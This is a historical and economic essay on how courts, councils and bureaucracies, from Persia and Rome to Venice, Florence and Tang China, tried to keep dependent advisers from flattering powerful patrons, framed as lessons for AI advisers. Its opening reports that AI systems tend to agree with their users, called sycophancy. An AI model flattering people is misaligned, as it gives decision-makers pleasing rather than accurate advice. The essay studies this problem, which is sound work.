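# How courts, churches and councils kept advisers honest with powerful patrons, and what this suggests for AI advisers

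## Why dependent advisers flatter, and how to judge a safeguard

Powerful people rely on others for information and advice, and those advisers usually depend on them for a post, an income or their safety. That dependence gives advisers a reason to say what pleases. Writers on government have complained about this since antiquity, and some courts, churches and councils set up safeguards against it, including paid critics, licensed fools, officials whose job was to argue the other side, secret ballots, and rules about who speaks first in a meeting. Heads of government and chief executives now also consult AI systems, which tend to agree with whoever is using them. AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

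In this report, a *patron* is a powerful person, such as a king, pope, minister or chief executive, who receives advice and controls the adviser's position. An *adviser* is a person or AI system that gives a patron information or judgement but does not make the decision. *Flattery* means telling a patron what pleases him instead of what the adviser believes, and it includes staying silent. *Reprisal* is any loss an adviser suffers for unwelcome advice, from lost favour to death.

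Counting silence as flattery stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, but it keeps the ancient authors' emphasis on dependence. *Flattery, Truth-telling, and Social Theory* describes the flatterer of Greek comedy and philosophy as someone who depends on the rich or powerful and therefore has to praise them.

### A question at the Persian court

The Greek historian Herodotus, in his *Histories* (trans. A. D. Godley, 1920), tells a story about Cambyses, king of Persia in the 520s BC. Cambyses asked Prexaspes, a courtier who carried his messages and whose son was the royal cupbearer, what the Persians thought of him. Prexaspes said that they praised him highly for everything else but thought he was too fond of wine. Even this gentle criticism made Cambyses furious, and he took it to mean that his subjects thought he was mad.

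Cambyses also remembered once asking some Persians how he compared with his father, Cyrus. They told him he was the better man, because he held everything Cyrus had held and had added Egypt and the sea. Croesus, the deposed king of Lydia, was in the room and disagreed. He said Cambyses was not yet his father's equal, because he had no son like the one Cyrus had left behind. This delighted Cambyses.

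So Cambyses proposed a test. He would shoot at Prexaspes' son, who was standing in the porch, and the Persians would be proved wrong about him only if the arrow went through the boy's heart. He shot the boy, had the body opened, found the arrow in the heart and asked the father whether he had ever seen such marksmanship. Herodotus writes that Prexaspes, fearing for his own life, replied that he did not think the god himself could shoot so well.

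Prexaspes gave the king one piece of unwelcome information, at the king's own request, and his next answer was flattery. Croesus contradicted everyone else present and told the king to his face that he fell short, but his whole speech was a compliment. Anyone who judged the king's advisers by whether they disagreed would have thought Croesus was the honest one.

### The adviser's choice in numbers

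Few advisers serve a patron like Cambyses, but a small chance of a large loss is enough to keep most of them quiet. As an invented example, suppose an adviser thinks his patron is about to make a mistake. If he speaks, there is a 20 per cent chance that the patron listens and is grateful, which is worth 10 to the adviser, and a 10 per cent chance that the patron takes offence and retaliates, which is a loss of 50. Otherwise nothing happens. The expected value of speaking is 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = −3, and the value of silence is 0, so he stays silent. If the chance of reprisal falls to 3 per cent, the expected value of speaking rises to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and he speaks. With the other figures unchanged, speaking is better than silence only when the chance of reprisal is below 4 per cent.

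Each safeguard is an attempt to change one of these numbers:

| What changes (invented figures) | Expected gain from speaking | Expected loss from speaking | Speaking is worth | Silence is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Reprisal becomes rarer (0.1 to 0.03) | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Reprisal becomes milder (50 to 15) | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| The patron listens more often (0.2 to 0.6) | 6 | 5 | +1 | 0 |
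| Silence carries a penalty of 4 | 2 | 5 | −3 | −4 |

Hiding an adviser's name makes reprisal less likely. A secure term of office makes reprisal milder, because the patron can withdraw his favour but not the post. An official duty to criticise gives the adviser something to lose by staying silent. In the last row, the adviser speaks even though he expects to be worse off for it.

The sum includes only the adviser's own gains and losses. Avoiding a disastrous war may be worth thousands to the kingdom, but the adviser still gains only 10. Setting the value of silence at 0 is also generous to the patron, since active praise often brings the adviser some reward. A safeguard meant to change one number can also change another by accident. Suppose anonymity lowers the chance of reprisal to 0.03, but the patron takes unsigned advice less seriously and the chance that he listens drops to 0.05. Speaking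 is then worth 0.5 − 1.5, or −1, so the protected adviser is still better off staying silent.

Real advisers have to guess these probabilities, largely from what happened to the last person who spoke up, so one conspicuous punishment can make a whole court think speaking up is riskier.

### How a fair-minded patron ends up with yes-men

A patron who wants the truth and punishes nobody can still find that everyone agrees with him. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed how this happens in firms that judge workers by a supervisor's opinion rather than an objective measure of output.

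Robin Hanson, another economist, sets out the basic model in *Why Yes Men*. A boss needs to know some quantity. An employee can investigate it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate becomes. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own and wants to pay for hard work. But if the true figure never comes to light, he can check the employee's estimate only against his own, so he pays more the closer the two are.

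The scheme works as long as the adviser doesn't know what the patron thinks. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a minister asks an officer how many warships a rival has, and the officer counts 100. If he has no idea what the minister thinks, his best guess at the minister's impression is also about 100, since that impression is a rough estimate of the same fleet. Honest reporting pays best, and careful counting pays better than careless counting. But if the officer learns that the minister believes the number is 60, he earns most by reporting 60. He would do better to skip the count and befriend the minister's secretary to find out what the minister believes. If he has only a hint of the minister's view, he shifts his answer part of the way towards it. Either way, the minister hears a number like his own from an expert and becomes surer of it.

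In Prendergast's account, the pressure to conform comes from the patron's attempt to reward effort, not from anyone's vanity or cowardice. He concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest, even though incentive pay is how it gets them to work hard. He also expects firms with this problem to centralise their decisions more, presumably because there is little reason to delegate to subordinates who repeat their superior's view. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) applies the argument to executives and adds another reason why subordinates avoid contradicting a superior. They can foresee that a superior who hears a conclusion different from his own may doubt their competence or start auditing their reasoning.

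Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute Prendergast's conclusion that a patron must choose between effort and honesty. They show that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both. This corrects Prendergast for companies that can write such a contract and rely on a judge to enforce it. But no judge enforces a king's promise to his minister, so Prendergast's conclusion may well describe royal courts better than it describes the firms he had in mind.

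Hanson himself objects that real bosses do not act as the model implies. A boss who paid for agreement because he wanted accuracy would hide his opinion for as long as possible, but bosses with yes-men generally make theirs known. Hanson suggests that they are displaying dominance, or that somebody higher up judges them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Dominance seems to fit Cambyses better, since anyone he asked to compare him with his father must have known which answer he wanted.

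In the model, one way to avoid this problem is to check the advice later. If the rival fleet sails into view, the minister can count it and pay the adviser for accuracy instead of agreement. Much advice to rulers can't be checked this way, because nobody sees what would have happened if the ruler had chosen differently.

### Prudence, character and rules

Niccolò Machiavelli devoted chapter 23 of *The Prince*, written in 1513, to flatterers. He argues that a prince can protect himself from them only by letting people know that the truth does not offend him, but that people stop respecting a prince if everyone may tell him the truth. The prince should therefore choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only on matters he raises. He should ask them about everything, listen patiently, then decide by himself and stick to the decision. Each counsellor should know that the more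 freely he speaks, the more the prince will favour him. If the prince finds that someone has kept the truth from him, he should show his anger. In the terms of the table, these rules raise the reward for candour and penalise silence.

His bad example is the emperor Maximilian I, who told nobody his plans. The people around him found out only when he began to carry them out. They then objected and he gave way, so he kept undoing one day what he had done the day before.

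Machiavelli then argues that a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice. If he has several counsellors, they will disagree, each pursuing his own interests, and he will be unable to reconcile them or see through them. If he hands everything to one very prudent man, he may be well governed, but only for a short time, because that man will take the state from him. Machiavelli concludes that good counsel comes from the prince's own prudence, whoever seems to supply it.

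Prexaspes is an uncomfortable case for this scheme because he stood high in the king's favour and was answering a question the king had asked. Machiavelli could reply, correctly, that Cambyses was not a prudent prince. But every protection in the chapter is a promise made by the patron, and advisers can rely on such a promise most when the patron is unlikely to punish them anyway.

In *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend", translated by Frank Cole Babbitt in 1927), Plutarch traces the problem further back, to the patron's character. Self-love makes us our own first flatterers, which leaves us open to flattery from others. His remedy is to review our own faults until we feel the need for a friend who will criticize us too. He advises testing that friend before we need him, as we would test a coin.

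Plutarch's main example somewhat weakens his argument. Alexander the Great said that his need for sleep and his passion for women made him doubt the people who called him a god. Yet Plutarch also reports that flatterers worked on Alexander until he destroyed Callisthenes, Parmenio and Philotas and let his courtiers worship him. Their leader, Medius, taught them to slander good men without fear, because the scar would remain even if the wound healed. A rival whom the patron listens to can thus put an adviser in danger. Plutarch also expects advisers to choose the right time to be frank, and compares frankness to a medicine that does nothing but cause pain when given at the wrong time.

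Erasmus addressed *The Education of a Christian Prince* (1516) to the future emperor Charles V. A people that inherits its ruler cannot pick a good one, he reasons, so its chief hope lies in his education, and it should choose his tutor as carefully as it would have chosen him. He borrows a remark from the philosopher Carneades: kings' sons learn nothing properly except riding, because a horse does not know that its rider is a prince and throws him if he rides badly. Everyone else bends, in Erasmus's view, including tutors, preachers, physicians and sometimes the royal confessor. He thinks the deadliest flatterers are those who flatter under a show of candour, which would cover Croesus nicely. (The book's dedication assures the young Charles that he needs nobody's advice and that he surpasses Alexander in good fortune.)

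The historian Elizabeth Stice, in Genealogies of Modernity's *Steering Clear of Sycophants*, observes that Machiavelli and Erasmus agree about flatterers despite disagreeing about most things. Both also doubt that virtue alone is enough. Erasmus wants anyone who corrupts a young prince with flattery to be punished publicly, and in grave cases put to death. Machiavelli admits that men will prove untrue "unless they are kept honest by constraint."

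Offices and rules can provide a constraint that does not depend on the prince's mood. An office can carry a duty to criticise, a salary that does not vary with favour, or a term that the patron cannot easily cut short. A council can have a fixed way of taking opinions, a subject on which Francis Bacon later advised rulers. Prendergast and Topel, in *Favoritism in Organizations*, find a similar logic in companies whose supervisors have favourites. Such companies make pay less sensitive to performance, attach wages to jobs and give out rewards by bureaucratic procedure, even though these procedures are inefficient once the facts of a case are known. The alternative is to monitor supervisors directly, but one drawback is that this also creates yes-men.

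A large field experiment gives some support to the view that an arrangement can matter apart from the people in it. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (2022), a research summary from BFI at the University of Chicago, describes how Alain de Janvry and colleagues worked with two Chinese provincial governments and 3,785 junior civil servants in 788 townships. Each recruit answered to two supervisors, a party leader and an administrative one, whose opinions decided who would get a coveted permanent contract. The researchers picked one supervisor at random as the evaluator. Some recruits learned at the start which supervisor it was, and the rest only at the end.

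Recruits who knew which supervisor would evaluate them put more effort into the tasks he assigned, and he rated them markedly higher than the other supervisor did. That gap disappeared among recruits who did not know who their evaluator was. The recruits who did not know also did better work overall, going by their colleagues' and supervisors' ratings and their pay. Because recruits were assigned to the two schemes at random, a difference in character cannot explain the result.

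The experiment measured effort, though, not candour, and its evidence on simple flattery was only suggestive. A king also cannot hide from his ministers that he will decide their future. Rules can help keep advisers honest, probably more so where someone other than the patron can enforce them. Where the patron can rewrite the rules at will, he needs the prudence both to hear the advice and to leave the rules alone. The most famous cases tend to combine rules with a prudent patron. Wei Zheng, the celebrated critic at the court of Tang China, had an official position from which to criticise and an emperor, Taizong, who had decided to tolerate it.

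### Three tests

To judge a safeguard, we have to ask whether the adviser gave unwelcome advice, whether it changed the decision, and whether the adviser escaped reprisal. Prexaspes gave unwelcome advice, but it changed nothing and he lost his son. Croesus came to no harm in that conversation, but he had said nothing unwelcome, so his safety is not evidence that a safeguard protected him.

An arrangement can do well on one of these tests and still be close to useless. Critics may submit memorials for decades without any ruler acting on them. A minister may talk his patron out of a bad plan but lose his post a year later, which teaches his colleagues to keep quiet.

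The test of influence is the hardest to apply, because a patron who gives way may have been wavering already, or may have wanted someone to blame for backing down. Detecting reprisal takes patience, since it can come long afterwards on a different charge. The tests also do not measure whether the advice was good. A courtier who talks a king out of a sound policy and goes unpunished passes all three. Where later events showed who was right, that is useful separate evidence.

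### What the record leaves out

The evidence comes mostly from stories, which mislead in fairly predictable ways. Officials wrote many of the court histories, especially in China, and they admired colleagues who stood up to rulers. They had a professional interest in showing that good emperors listened and bad ones did not. Erasmus also warned his prince about historians, because he thought Livy and Sallust did not weigh everything they told and Herodotus wrote to give pleasure. The story of Prexaspes calls for the same caution, since Herodotus wrote it down nearly a century after the event and marks parts of it as hearsay.

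Famous cases are also more likely to survive than ordinary ones, and disagreement that advisers never voice leaves no record. Suppose advisers at some court disagree with the king on 100 occasions and say nothing on 90 of them. On the 10 occasions when they speak, the king changes his mind three times, ignores the advice six times and has one adviser executed. A chronicler records only the three successes and the execution. A later reader would conclude that candour worked three times out of four, although it changed the king's mind on only 3 of the 100 occasions when his advisers disagreed with him.

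Some of the missing evidence would count in favour of the safeguards. Chroniclers had nothing to write about when a king dropped a plan after private advice, or never proposed it because he knew what his critics would say. The surviving stories may therefore exaggerate how often advisers spoke up and how dangerous it was, and reading more of them cannot correct for both. Records kept for other purposes, such as minutes, lists of appointments and dismissals, or vote tallies, are more useful. So are cases in which the rule changed while the patron and his advisers stayed the same.

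## Choosing advisers and limiting their terms

One old way to keep advisers honest is rotation, in which they serve a short fixed term and then have to leave, often with a ban on coming straight back. A councillor with a month left to serve loses only that month if the king dismisses him, so he has less to lose by displeasing the king than a minister who hopes to stay for life. A short term also gives an adviser little time to put his friends into other posts and build a faction.

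An adviser who will soon leave may still flatter the patron if the patron controls what he does next. Suppose, using invented figures, that an adviser has two months left in office and each is worth 1 to him. If someone else will give him his next post, he risks losing 2 by speaking his mind. If the patron will give it, and it is worth 40, he risks losing 42. A ban on immediate return to office matters for a similar reason, because an adviser who hopes for a second term has the most reason to please the patron near the end of his first.

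Rotation deprives the patron of expertise. An adviser who needs four months to understand the state's finances is useful for only two months of a six-month term, and then he leaves with what he has learned. Replacing or resetting an AI model can cause a similar loss. Rotation also gives advisers less influence. A patron who dislikes their advice can wait for the next group to arrive, and his permanent staff will usually know more about the business than advisers who started last month.

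### Augustus's committee of senators

Augustus, the first Roman emperor, kept the senate, an assembly of former magistrates, but took most business first to a small committee of its members. According to Cassius Dio (*Roman History, 53.21*), the committee served for six months and consisted of the two consuls (the highest annual magistrates), or only one when Augustus was the other, along with one man from each of the other kinds of official and fifteen senators drawn by lot from the rest. Suetonius (*The Life of Augustus, 35*) also describes councils, chosen by lot for six months, that discussed matters with Augustus before the whole senate did.

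Neither author mentions a ban on serving twice, but choosing advisers by lot made one almost unnecessary. With thirty places a year to fill from roughly 600 senators, each could expect a turn about once in twenty years. An adviser chosen this way had no sponsor to thank and no realistic prospect of renewal.

The committee handled serious business. An inscription from Cyrene, in modern Libya, preserves a senate decree of 4 BC that Augustus had first discussed with its members, who were drawn by lot from the senators. The decree made it easier for people in the provinces to recover money that Roman officials had extorted from them. Many of those officials were senators, so the committee was considering a measure against its own members' interests, though we don't know what any of them said about it.

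Cassius Dio reports that Augustus invited advice on his laws from everybody, allowed complete freedom of speech and changed some provisions as a result. A few lines later he adds that nothing was done that did not please Augustus. He also says that the emperor nominated some magistrates himself and kept anyone he thought unfit out of the other posts. Senators could leave the advisory committee after six months, but Augustus still had a say over every promotion in their careers.

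Augustus also helped decide who was eligible for the draw. Suetonius says he cut back a senate that had grown to more than a thousand members. In one of the two rounds of cuts, he and his general Agrippa drew up the list themselves. People believed that he presided over it wearing a coat of mail and a sword, with ten burly friends around his chair. Senators could approach only one at a time, after their robes had been searched. A lottery among the senators who remained was still random, but it did not draw from his critics.

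Augustus could also take the most delicate questions to counsellors he had picked himself. When Herod the Great died in 4 BC, Augustus discussed the future of Judaea with a group of them that included his sixteen-year-old grandson Gaius.

Historians disagree about how much real advice Augustus wanted. Lindholmer (2020), in *Cassius Dio's Ideal Government and the Imperial Senate*, argues that Dio describes genuine debate between Augustus and his advisers, but consultations of the full senate that were mostly for show. As part of the evidence, Lindholmer notes that Dio uses a verb that implies examining a matter beforehand. Jesper Madsen, whom Lindholmer cites as a dissenter, thinks Augustus really wanted the senate's views. Lindholmer's contrast seems right as a reading of Dio, but it depends partly on calling the advisers "handpicked", which is an odd word for fifteen men chosen by lot. Dio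 was also writing some two centuries later and had probably been an emperor's adviser himself. He praised Septimius Severus for letting advisers speak freely, so he had reason to think well of such councils.

According to Cassius Dio (*Roman History* 56.28), in AD 13, the year before he died, Augustus asked for twenty counsellors to serve for a year, saying he was too old to attend the senate often. Lindholmer notes that counsellors were no longer chosen by lot. Tiberius, his intended successor, joined the discussions, along with the consuls, the consuls designate, Augustus's adopted grandsons and anyone else Augustus invited. Whatever Augustus resolved with this group now counted as a decision of the whole senate.

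Here the rule changed while the patron stayed the same. Dio comments that Augustus gained only privileges he had already possessed in practice. If so, choosing advisers by lot for six-month terms had not restrained him much. This comparison of the two rules is weak, though, because Augustus lived only briefly under the new one.

At about the same time, Augustus asked the senate to suggest alternatives to a five per cent tax on inheritances, which nearly everyone resented. He told his grandsons Germanicus and Drusus to say nothing, because senators would take any opinion of theirs for his own command and adopt it without considering others. The senators sent in written proposals and were willing to accept any other tax. Augustus then announced a levy on land and houses and sent men out to list everybody's property, without saying what the rate would be. Fearing something worse, the senators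 settled for the five per cent. Dio thinks Augustus planned this from the start. Nobody punished the senators for their unwelcome advice, but the tax stayed.

Tiberius kept up the practice of taking advisers. In a passage that Lindholmer quotes, Dio says that Tiberius at first let people argue against him, sometimes lost the vote and bore no grudge. Suetonius writes in *Tiberius* that the emperor asked for twenty of the most eminent men in Rome as counsellors, then destroyed all but two or three of them on one pretext or another. Suetonius enjoyed stories about Tiberius's cruelty and may have exaggerated the number. A fixed term could have done little to protect these men, because an emperor can kill a former adviser as easily as a serving one.

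### Venice's ducal councillors

The doge, Venice's elected head of state, was nearly the opposite case, because he did not control his advisers' careers. MUVE's *Il Doge* (2020), from the foundation that runs the city's museums, describes how the doges grew more powerful for two centuries after 810, and how some passed the office to their sons amid conflicts and violent deaths. By the eleventh century the city had ended dynastic claims. It gave the doge councillors and, on his election, made him swear an oath that limited his powers.

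The doge's council in Venice probably began between 1172 and 1178, according to *Minor Consiglio* (Da Mosto, 1937), part of a guide to the Venetian state archive by one of its directors. The Great Council, the large assembly of the ruling class, elected two councillors at first and later six, one for each district of the city. Councillors served for a year and then had to stay out of office for another year, a gap the Venetians later extended to sixteen months. Other accounts give a term of eight months. The doge's relatives could not serve. Anyone elected faced serious penalties for refusing, so a man who feared a quarrel with the doge could not simply decline the job.

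These councillors could do more than advise. They presided over all the republic's councils alongside the doge and governed when his office was vacant. At first only a majority of them could propose a law, but later a minority could, and eventually a single councillor. Any one of them could also summon the Great Council, so if a doge ignored his advisers, a councillor could take the matter to the people who had elected them both.

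Venice let its doge speak freely but gave his councillors the means to oppose him. According to History Walks Venice's *Doge*, he could propose any law in any council without consulting anyone first. To argue for it, he stood and took off his ducal cap, and all the patricians present had to stand too.

Da Mosto's account of the councillors' powers is not evidence that they used them or spoke frankly, but they at least had good incentives to do so. A councillor who annoyed the doge kept his seat and went back to the Great Council when his year was up. His next office depended on the votes of the other patricians, so he had more reason to flatter them than the doge. Secret ballots and boxes for written denunciations dealt with other parts of that problem.

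There is better evidence that the system prevented capture, in which one man or faction takes over the body meant to restrain him. No later doge made the office hereditary. Doge Marino Faliero plotted against the patricians in 1355 and was beheaded within days of the plot's discovery. The councillors were not solely responsible, because Venice also had the doge's oath, an increasingly elaborate election procedure and a powerful security committee, the Council of Ten.

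The doges' age probably helped too. They held office for life, but Merelo (2023) points out in *It's a Doge's Life* that long reigns were rare, which in effect limited their terms too. A councillor with a year to serve is much better placed against a doge who may have only a few years left than against a king who may reign for forty.

The patrician class as a whole held permanent power in Venice, and it also restricted the councillors' powers. The councillors lost their limited power to spend public money in 1441 and their authority to interpret the laws in 1446.

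### Florence's priors and the men who advised them

Florence rotated the people who received the advice. According to Machiavelli's history of the city, the office of prior was created in 1282 with a term of two months. By the middle of the fourteenth century, eight priors and a standard-bearer of justice formed the government, or Signoria. Committees of citizens voted on who was fit to serve, officials put the successful names into bags, and a draw every two months produced the new government. A prior who left office could not hold it again for at least two years.

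The priors, nine men who were replaced every eight weeks, needed help with wars and treaties that might last for years. They called in groups of leading citizens, sometimes a handful and sometimes dozens, to ask their opinions. A notary recorded who spoke and the substance of what each man said. The records of these consultations, known as *pratiche*, are among the fullest records of political advice from medieval Europe. The priors decided whom to invite, and a citizen could return any number of times. The same prominent men advised successive governments year after year.

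Some Florentine advisers spoke against popular policies. In 1429 Florence was considering a war to take the neighbouring city of Lucca. In Machiavelli's account, Rinaldo degli Albizzi argued for it and Niccolò da Uzzano, an older leader of the same party, argued against it. Machiavelli composed the speeches himself, as historians then did, so only the sides they took are useful as evidence. The city went to war, spent a great deal of money and failed to take Lucca. Uzzano's advice had been unwelcome and had not changed the decision, but he remained one of the most influential men in Florence. Short terms of office did little to make this possible. He could speak frankly because he was rich and had a following of his own.

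The two-month term made it hard for a prior to entrench himself, but it also made each draw worth fighting over. Machiavelli writes that Rinaldo paid Bernardo Guadagni's overdue taxes, which would otherwise have disqualified him from office. When Guadagni was drawn as standard-bearer in 1433, his government arrested Cosimo de' Medici, the banker who led the rival party, and exiled him. A year later the draw produced a government friendly to Cosimo, which recalled him, and Rinaldo went into exile.

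Cosimo left the priors and their two-month term in place, but his party gained control over the *accoppiatori*, the officials who filled the bags. For long periods these men put in so few names for each draw that they more or less chose the government. Cosimo himself served as standard-bearer only three times, for a total of six months in the thirty years he dominated the city. A prior who wanted to resist him had only two months to find allies and learn the job, and Cosimo could wait for that term to end.

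The Medici therefore benefited from a rule meant to stop any family from gaining too much. They also seem to have doubted rotation where they needed reliable help. In 1480 Cosimo's grandson Lorenzo set up a Council of Seventy, whose members stayed on for years and took over much of the important business. The surviving registers of consultations appear to break off at about that time and resume only after the city expelled the family in 1494.

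Augustus and the Medici both kept a lottery but influenced which names went into it. In Rome and Florence, the term limit applied to everyone except the most powerful man, who most needed limiting. Venice avoided this problem because the assembly that chose the councillors also held permanent power and wanted them to restrain the doge.

### Why a frightened ruler may prefer a fool

Besides doubting his advisers' honesty, a patron may fear that they will help somebody overthrow him. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this fear. A vizier was a Muslim ruler's chief minister, and in the model he stands for any close subordinate whom a plotter might try to win over. A better-informed vizier can better judge which plotters are likely to succeed, which makes him both useful and dangerous to the ruler.

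Suppose, using figures I have invented, that half of all plotters are strong and will win if the vizier joins them, while the other half are weak and will fail whatever he does. The vizier gains 10 from joining a successful plot and loses 30 from joining a failed one. If he cannot tell the two kinds apart, joining gives him an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, so he stays loyal. If he can tell them apart perfectly, he joins every strong plotter and gains 10 each time. With these figures, he becomes a danger once he judges plotters correctly more than three times in four.

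Suppose an able vizier's work is worth 20 a year to the ruler and a mediocre one's is worth 12, and that the ruler would lose 100 if he were overthrown. Suppose also that the mediocre vizier never dares to join a plot, while the able one joins half of them.

| Ruler's situation (invented figures) | Chance of a plot in a year | Cost of losing power | Value of able vizier | Value of mediocre vizier |
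|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 10% | 100 | 15 | 12 |
| Insecure | 30% | 100 | 5 | 12 |
| Secure, but has turned to repression | 9% | 200 | 11 | 12 |

The secure ruler hires the able man, but the insecure ruler does better with the mediocre one. The last row illustrates a later model, in which Egorov and Sonin add repression. Repression makes a plot less likely but makes losing power worse for the ruler, presumably because one who has killed his opponents cannot expect to retire safely. With more to lose, he puts more weight on loyalty and ends up with less able advisers, and bad decisions and repression then reinforce each other. Egorov and Sonin have in mind disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, when better-informed subordinates had no chance of stopping the policy.

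In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called the original a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but not precise forecasts. It also leaves out much that matters here. In the model, a vizier is loyal if he does not join a plot, even if he flatters his ruler into a ruinous war.

The same reasoning gives arguments both for and against rotating advisers. A short term keeps an adviser from learning who is strong and who is weak, and from gaining control of the guards or the treasury, so a nervous ruler could employ clever people without much risk. But he would be making them safe by keeping them ignorant, which was a large part of the problem with the fool. A short term also gives the adviser less to lose. Suppose the punishment for a failed plot is loss of office, and an adviser who is about to leave anyway would lose 5 instead of 30. Joining a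 plotter he knows nothing about is now worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Having less to lose makes it easier for an adviser to be honest, but it can also make betrayal more attractive, unless the penalty falls on something other than the job.

A ruler can safely hire the cleverest adviser available when no rival could reward that adviser for changing sides. This may be one reason so many courts relied on eunuchs, freed slaves and foreigners, who had no powerful family and poor prospects under a new regime. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, studies a related case in which the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and that choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. A subordinate with good prospects elsewhere has less reason to keep the dictator in power.

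Prospects elsewhere, however, help an adviser to be candid. Uzzano could contradict a war party because he did not live off anybody's favour. An adviser with no other possible patron loses everything if he offends the one he has, so a ruler may trust him more than other advisers but hear less from him. I expect such an adviser to be safe, well informed and agreeable.

An adviser with no rival patron can still be a danger to his ruler, because he may want the throne for himself. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a model in which a dictator's right-hand man can attempt a coup of his own. Machiavelli worried that a very prudent minister might take power from a prince who handed him everything. Tiberius raised Sejanus, the commander of his guard, higher than any other subject and then had him killed, along with many people connected with him.

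In all these models, the ruler picks his own advisers. A doge who feared his councillors might well have preferred less able ones, but the Great Council chose them, and he had to accept its choice.

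## Appointing official critics in Tang and Song China

The Venetian councillors could stand up to the doge because he had not chosen them, whereas Chinese emperors chose their critics, paid them and could dismiss them. These officials practised *jian*, usually translated as remonstrance, which meant giving critical advice to a superior. Sons could remonstrate with their parents and wives with their husbands, but Chinese governments also made it a job, so a critic who noticed the emperor making a mistake had a duty to tell him.

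Emperors had a practical reason to appoint official critics. McMullen (2012), in *Memorials and Essays*, cites an estimate that the Tang dynasty (618–907) governed between 50 and 70 million people with only 17,000 to 19,000 officials. An emperor who relied on the ordinary chain of command heard little about the provinces, and what he heard came through ministers with their own interests, so critics gave him a second source of information. Tang rulers also had the recent example of the Sui dynasty, which had fallen after less than forty years. Early Tang writers blamed its collapse on its intolerance of dissent.

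### The Tang posts

In principle every Tang official had a duty to remonstrate, but some held posts created for it. The early Tang emperors revived a group of seven critics that the last Sui ruler was said to have let lapse. In 643 Emperor Taizong gave two high-ranking grand councillors, whose titles had until then been honorary, the job of remonstrating over errors. Empress Wu, who took the throne herself in 690, added remembrancers and omissioners, whose Chinese titles refer to making good the ruler's shortcomings and picking up what he has missed. Within four years she had raised their number to twenty. (She also set up petition boxes for the general public.)

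The remembrancers and omissioners had a list of things to watch for, including unsuitable appointments, bad laws, unfair punishments, uncontrolled taxes and grievances among the people. They raised important matters aloud at court and put lesser ones in writing. They ranked only seventh and eighth in a hierarchy of nine grades but had great prestige. They stood in their own files at court assemblies, and when the large audience ended they went on with the emperor and chief ministers to the inner discussions, where they could object to a policy before the government had committed itself to it.

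From 716 the emperor formally appointed these critics himself. A government department filled most other posts at that level, so the change made it harder for a minister to choose his own critics. In 759 Emperor Suzong required a sealed report from each critic every ten days. By 761 he was asking for one a month.

Officials of the chancellery, the department that reviewed edicts, had a stronger power. They could send an edict back to the emperor with their objections attached, a procedure known informally as "returning with a pasted note". An emperor could ignore a critic's memorial, but a returned edict could not take effect until somebody dealt with it. However, the heads of the chancellery were usually chief ministers, or close to them, and had helped to make the policies they were supposed to check. The work fell to a less senior official, the grand secretary, who did it at least intermittently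 throughout the dynasty.

### Why the critics were junior

Omissioners, whose job was to correct the emperor, ranked near the bottom of the hierarchy. The poet Bai Juyi, who served as one, thought the low rank was deliberate. Young officials had fewer political ties and less status to protect, so they were freer to make radical criticisms.

Charles Hucker, a historian of the Ming dynasty, found similar reasoning throughout the Chinese tradition. Guy's *Heard on the Wind* (2021) reports that Hucker listed four features of the censors, a term that here includes the remonstrating officials. They had high prestige and autonomy. They wrote directly to the emperor, on whatever subjects and evidence they thought necessary. They were relatively young and low in rank, because people feared that men who rose further would come to love their positions more than their principles. And they moved between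 this work and other government jobs rather than specializing in it.

Guy adds that censors were vulnerable because no law protected them from the kind of accusations they made against others. People thought it bad form for an emperor to dismiss a censor, but emperors did it, and Ming emperors had critics beaten.

Low rank protects better against old loyalties than against ambition. A critic's post was a recognised route to rapid promotion for an able young man. His salary was small, but the emperor and his ministers controlled the promotions he could hope for over the following decades. The senators on Augustus's committee had been in much the same position. In China, the lack of specialist critics made the problem worse, since a critic might be working a year later under a minister he had attacked.

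Junior critics also lacked experience. McMullen points out that a man who had never run anything had to base his claim to be heard on the purity of his motives. His opponents could then avoid answering his argument about, for example, taxes by showing that he had dubious friends.

### Wei Zheng and the emperor who wanted to listen

Wei Zheng, the most famous critic in Chinese history, was a chancellor, one of the most senior ministers, for about thirteen years. He had earlier served Emperor Taizong's elder brother, the crown prince, and had urged him to get rid of Taizong. In 626 Taizong killed the crown prince and another brother and forced his father off the throne, but he took Wei into his service. New World Encyclopedia's *Wei Zheng* recounts that Taizong lamented Wei's death in 643 and compared him to a mirror.

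*The Big Cats Will Play* (McMullen, 2013) describes one of their disputes, which was about a tower. When Taizong's empress died in 636, he buried her at the site of the grand tomb he was preparing for himself. He then built a tower several storeys high in the palace park so that he could look out towards the site. Wei scornfully implied that Taizong was showing too little respect for his father, who had died the year before and had a much more modest tomb. The criticism was painful because Taizong had deposed his father. He wept and had the tower pulled down.

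Wei also protected other critics. In 634 a junior local official called Huangfu Decan complained that rebuilding the palaces at Luoyang, the second capital, burdened the people who lived nearby. Taizong was furious, even though officials were expected to raise such complaints. He backed down only after Wei, a senior official, intervened. He then rewarded Huangfu and affirmed the importance of remonstrance.

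The rebuilding shows how little a successful protest might achieve. In 630 Taizong ordered repairs to a hall at Luoyang and stopped them when an official objected. In 631 he planned to rebuild the complex, but another official, Dai Zhou, talked him out of it. Taizong later told a palace master carpenter to go ahead anyway. The carpenter built so extravagantly that Taizong lost his temper, dismissed him and had the work torn down. Another palace builder appears to have finished the rebuilding, and the emperor rewarded him generously. McMullen concludes that Taizong typically thanked a critic, gave him a present and ignored the advice.

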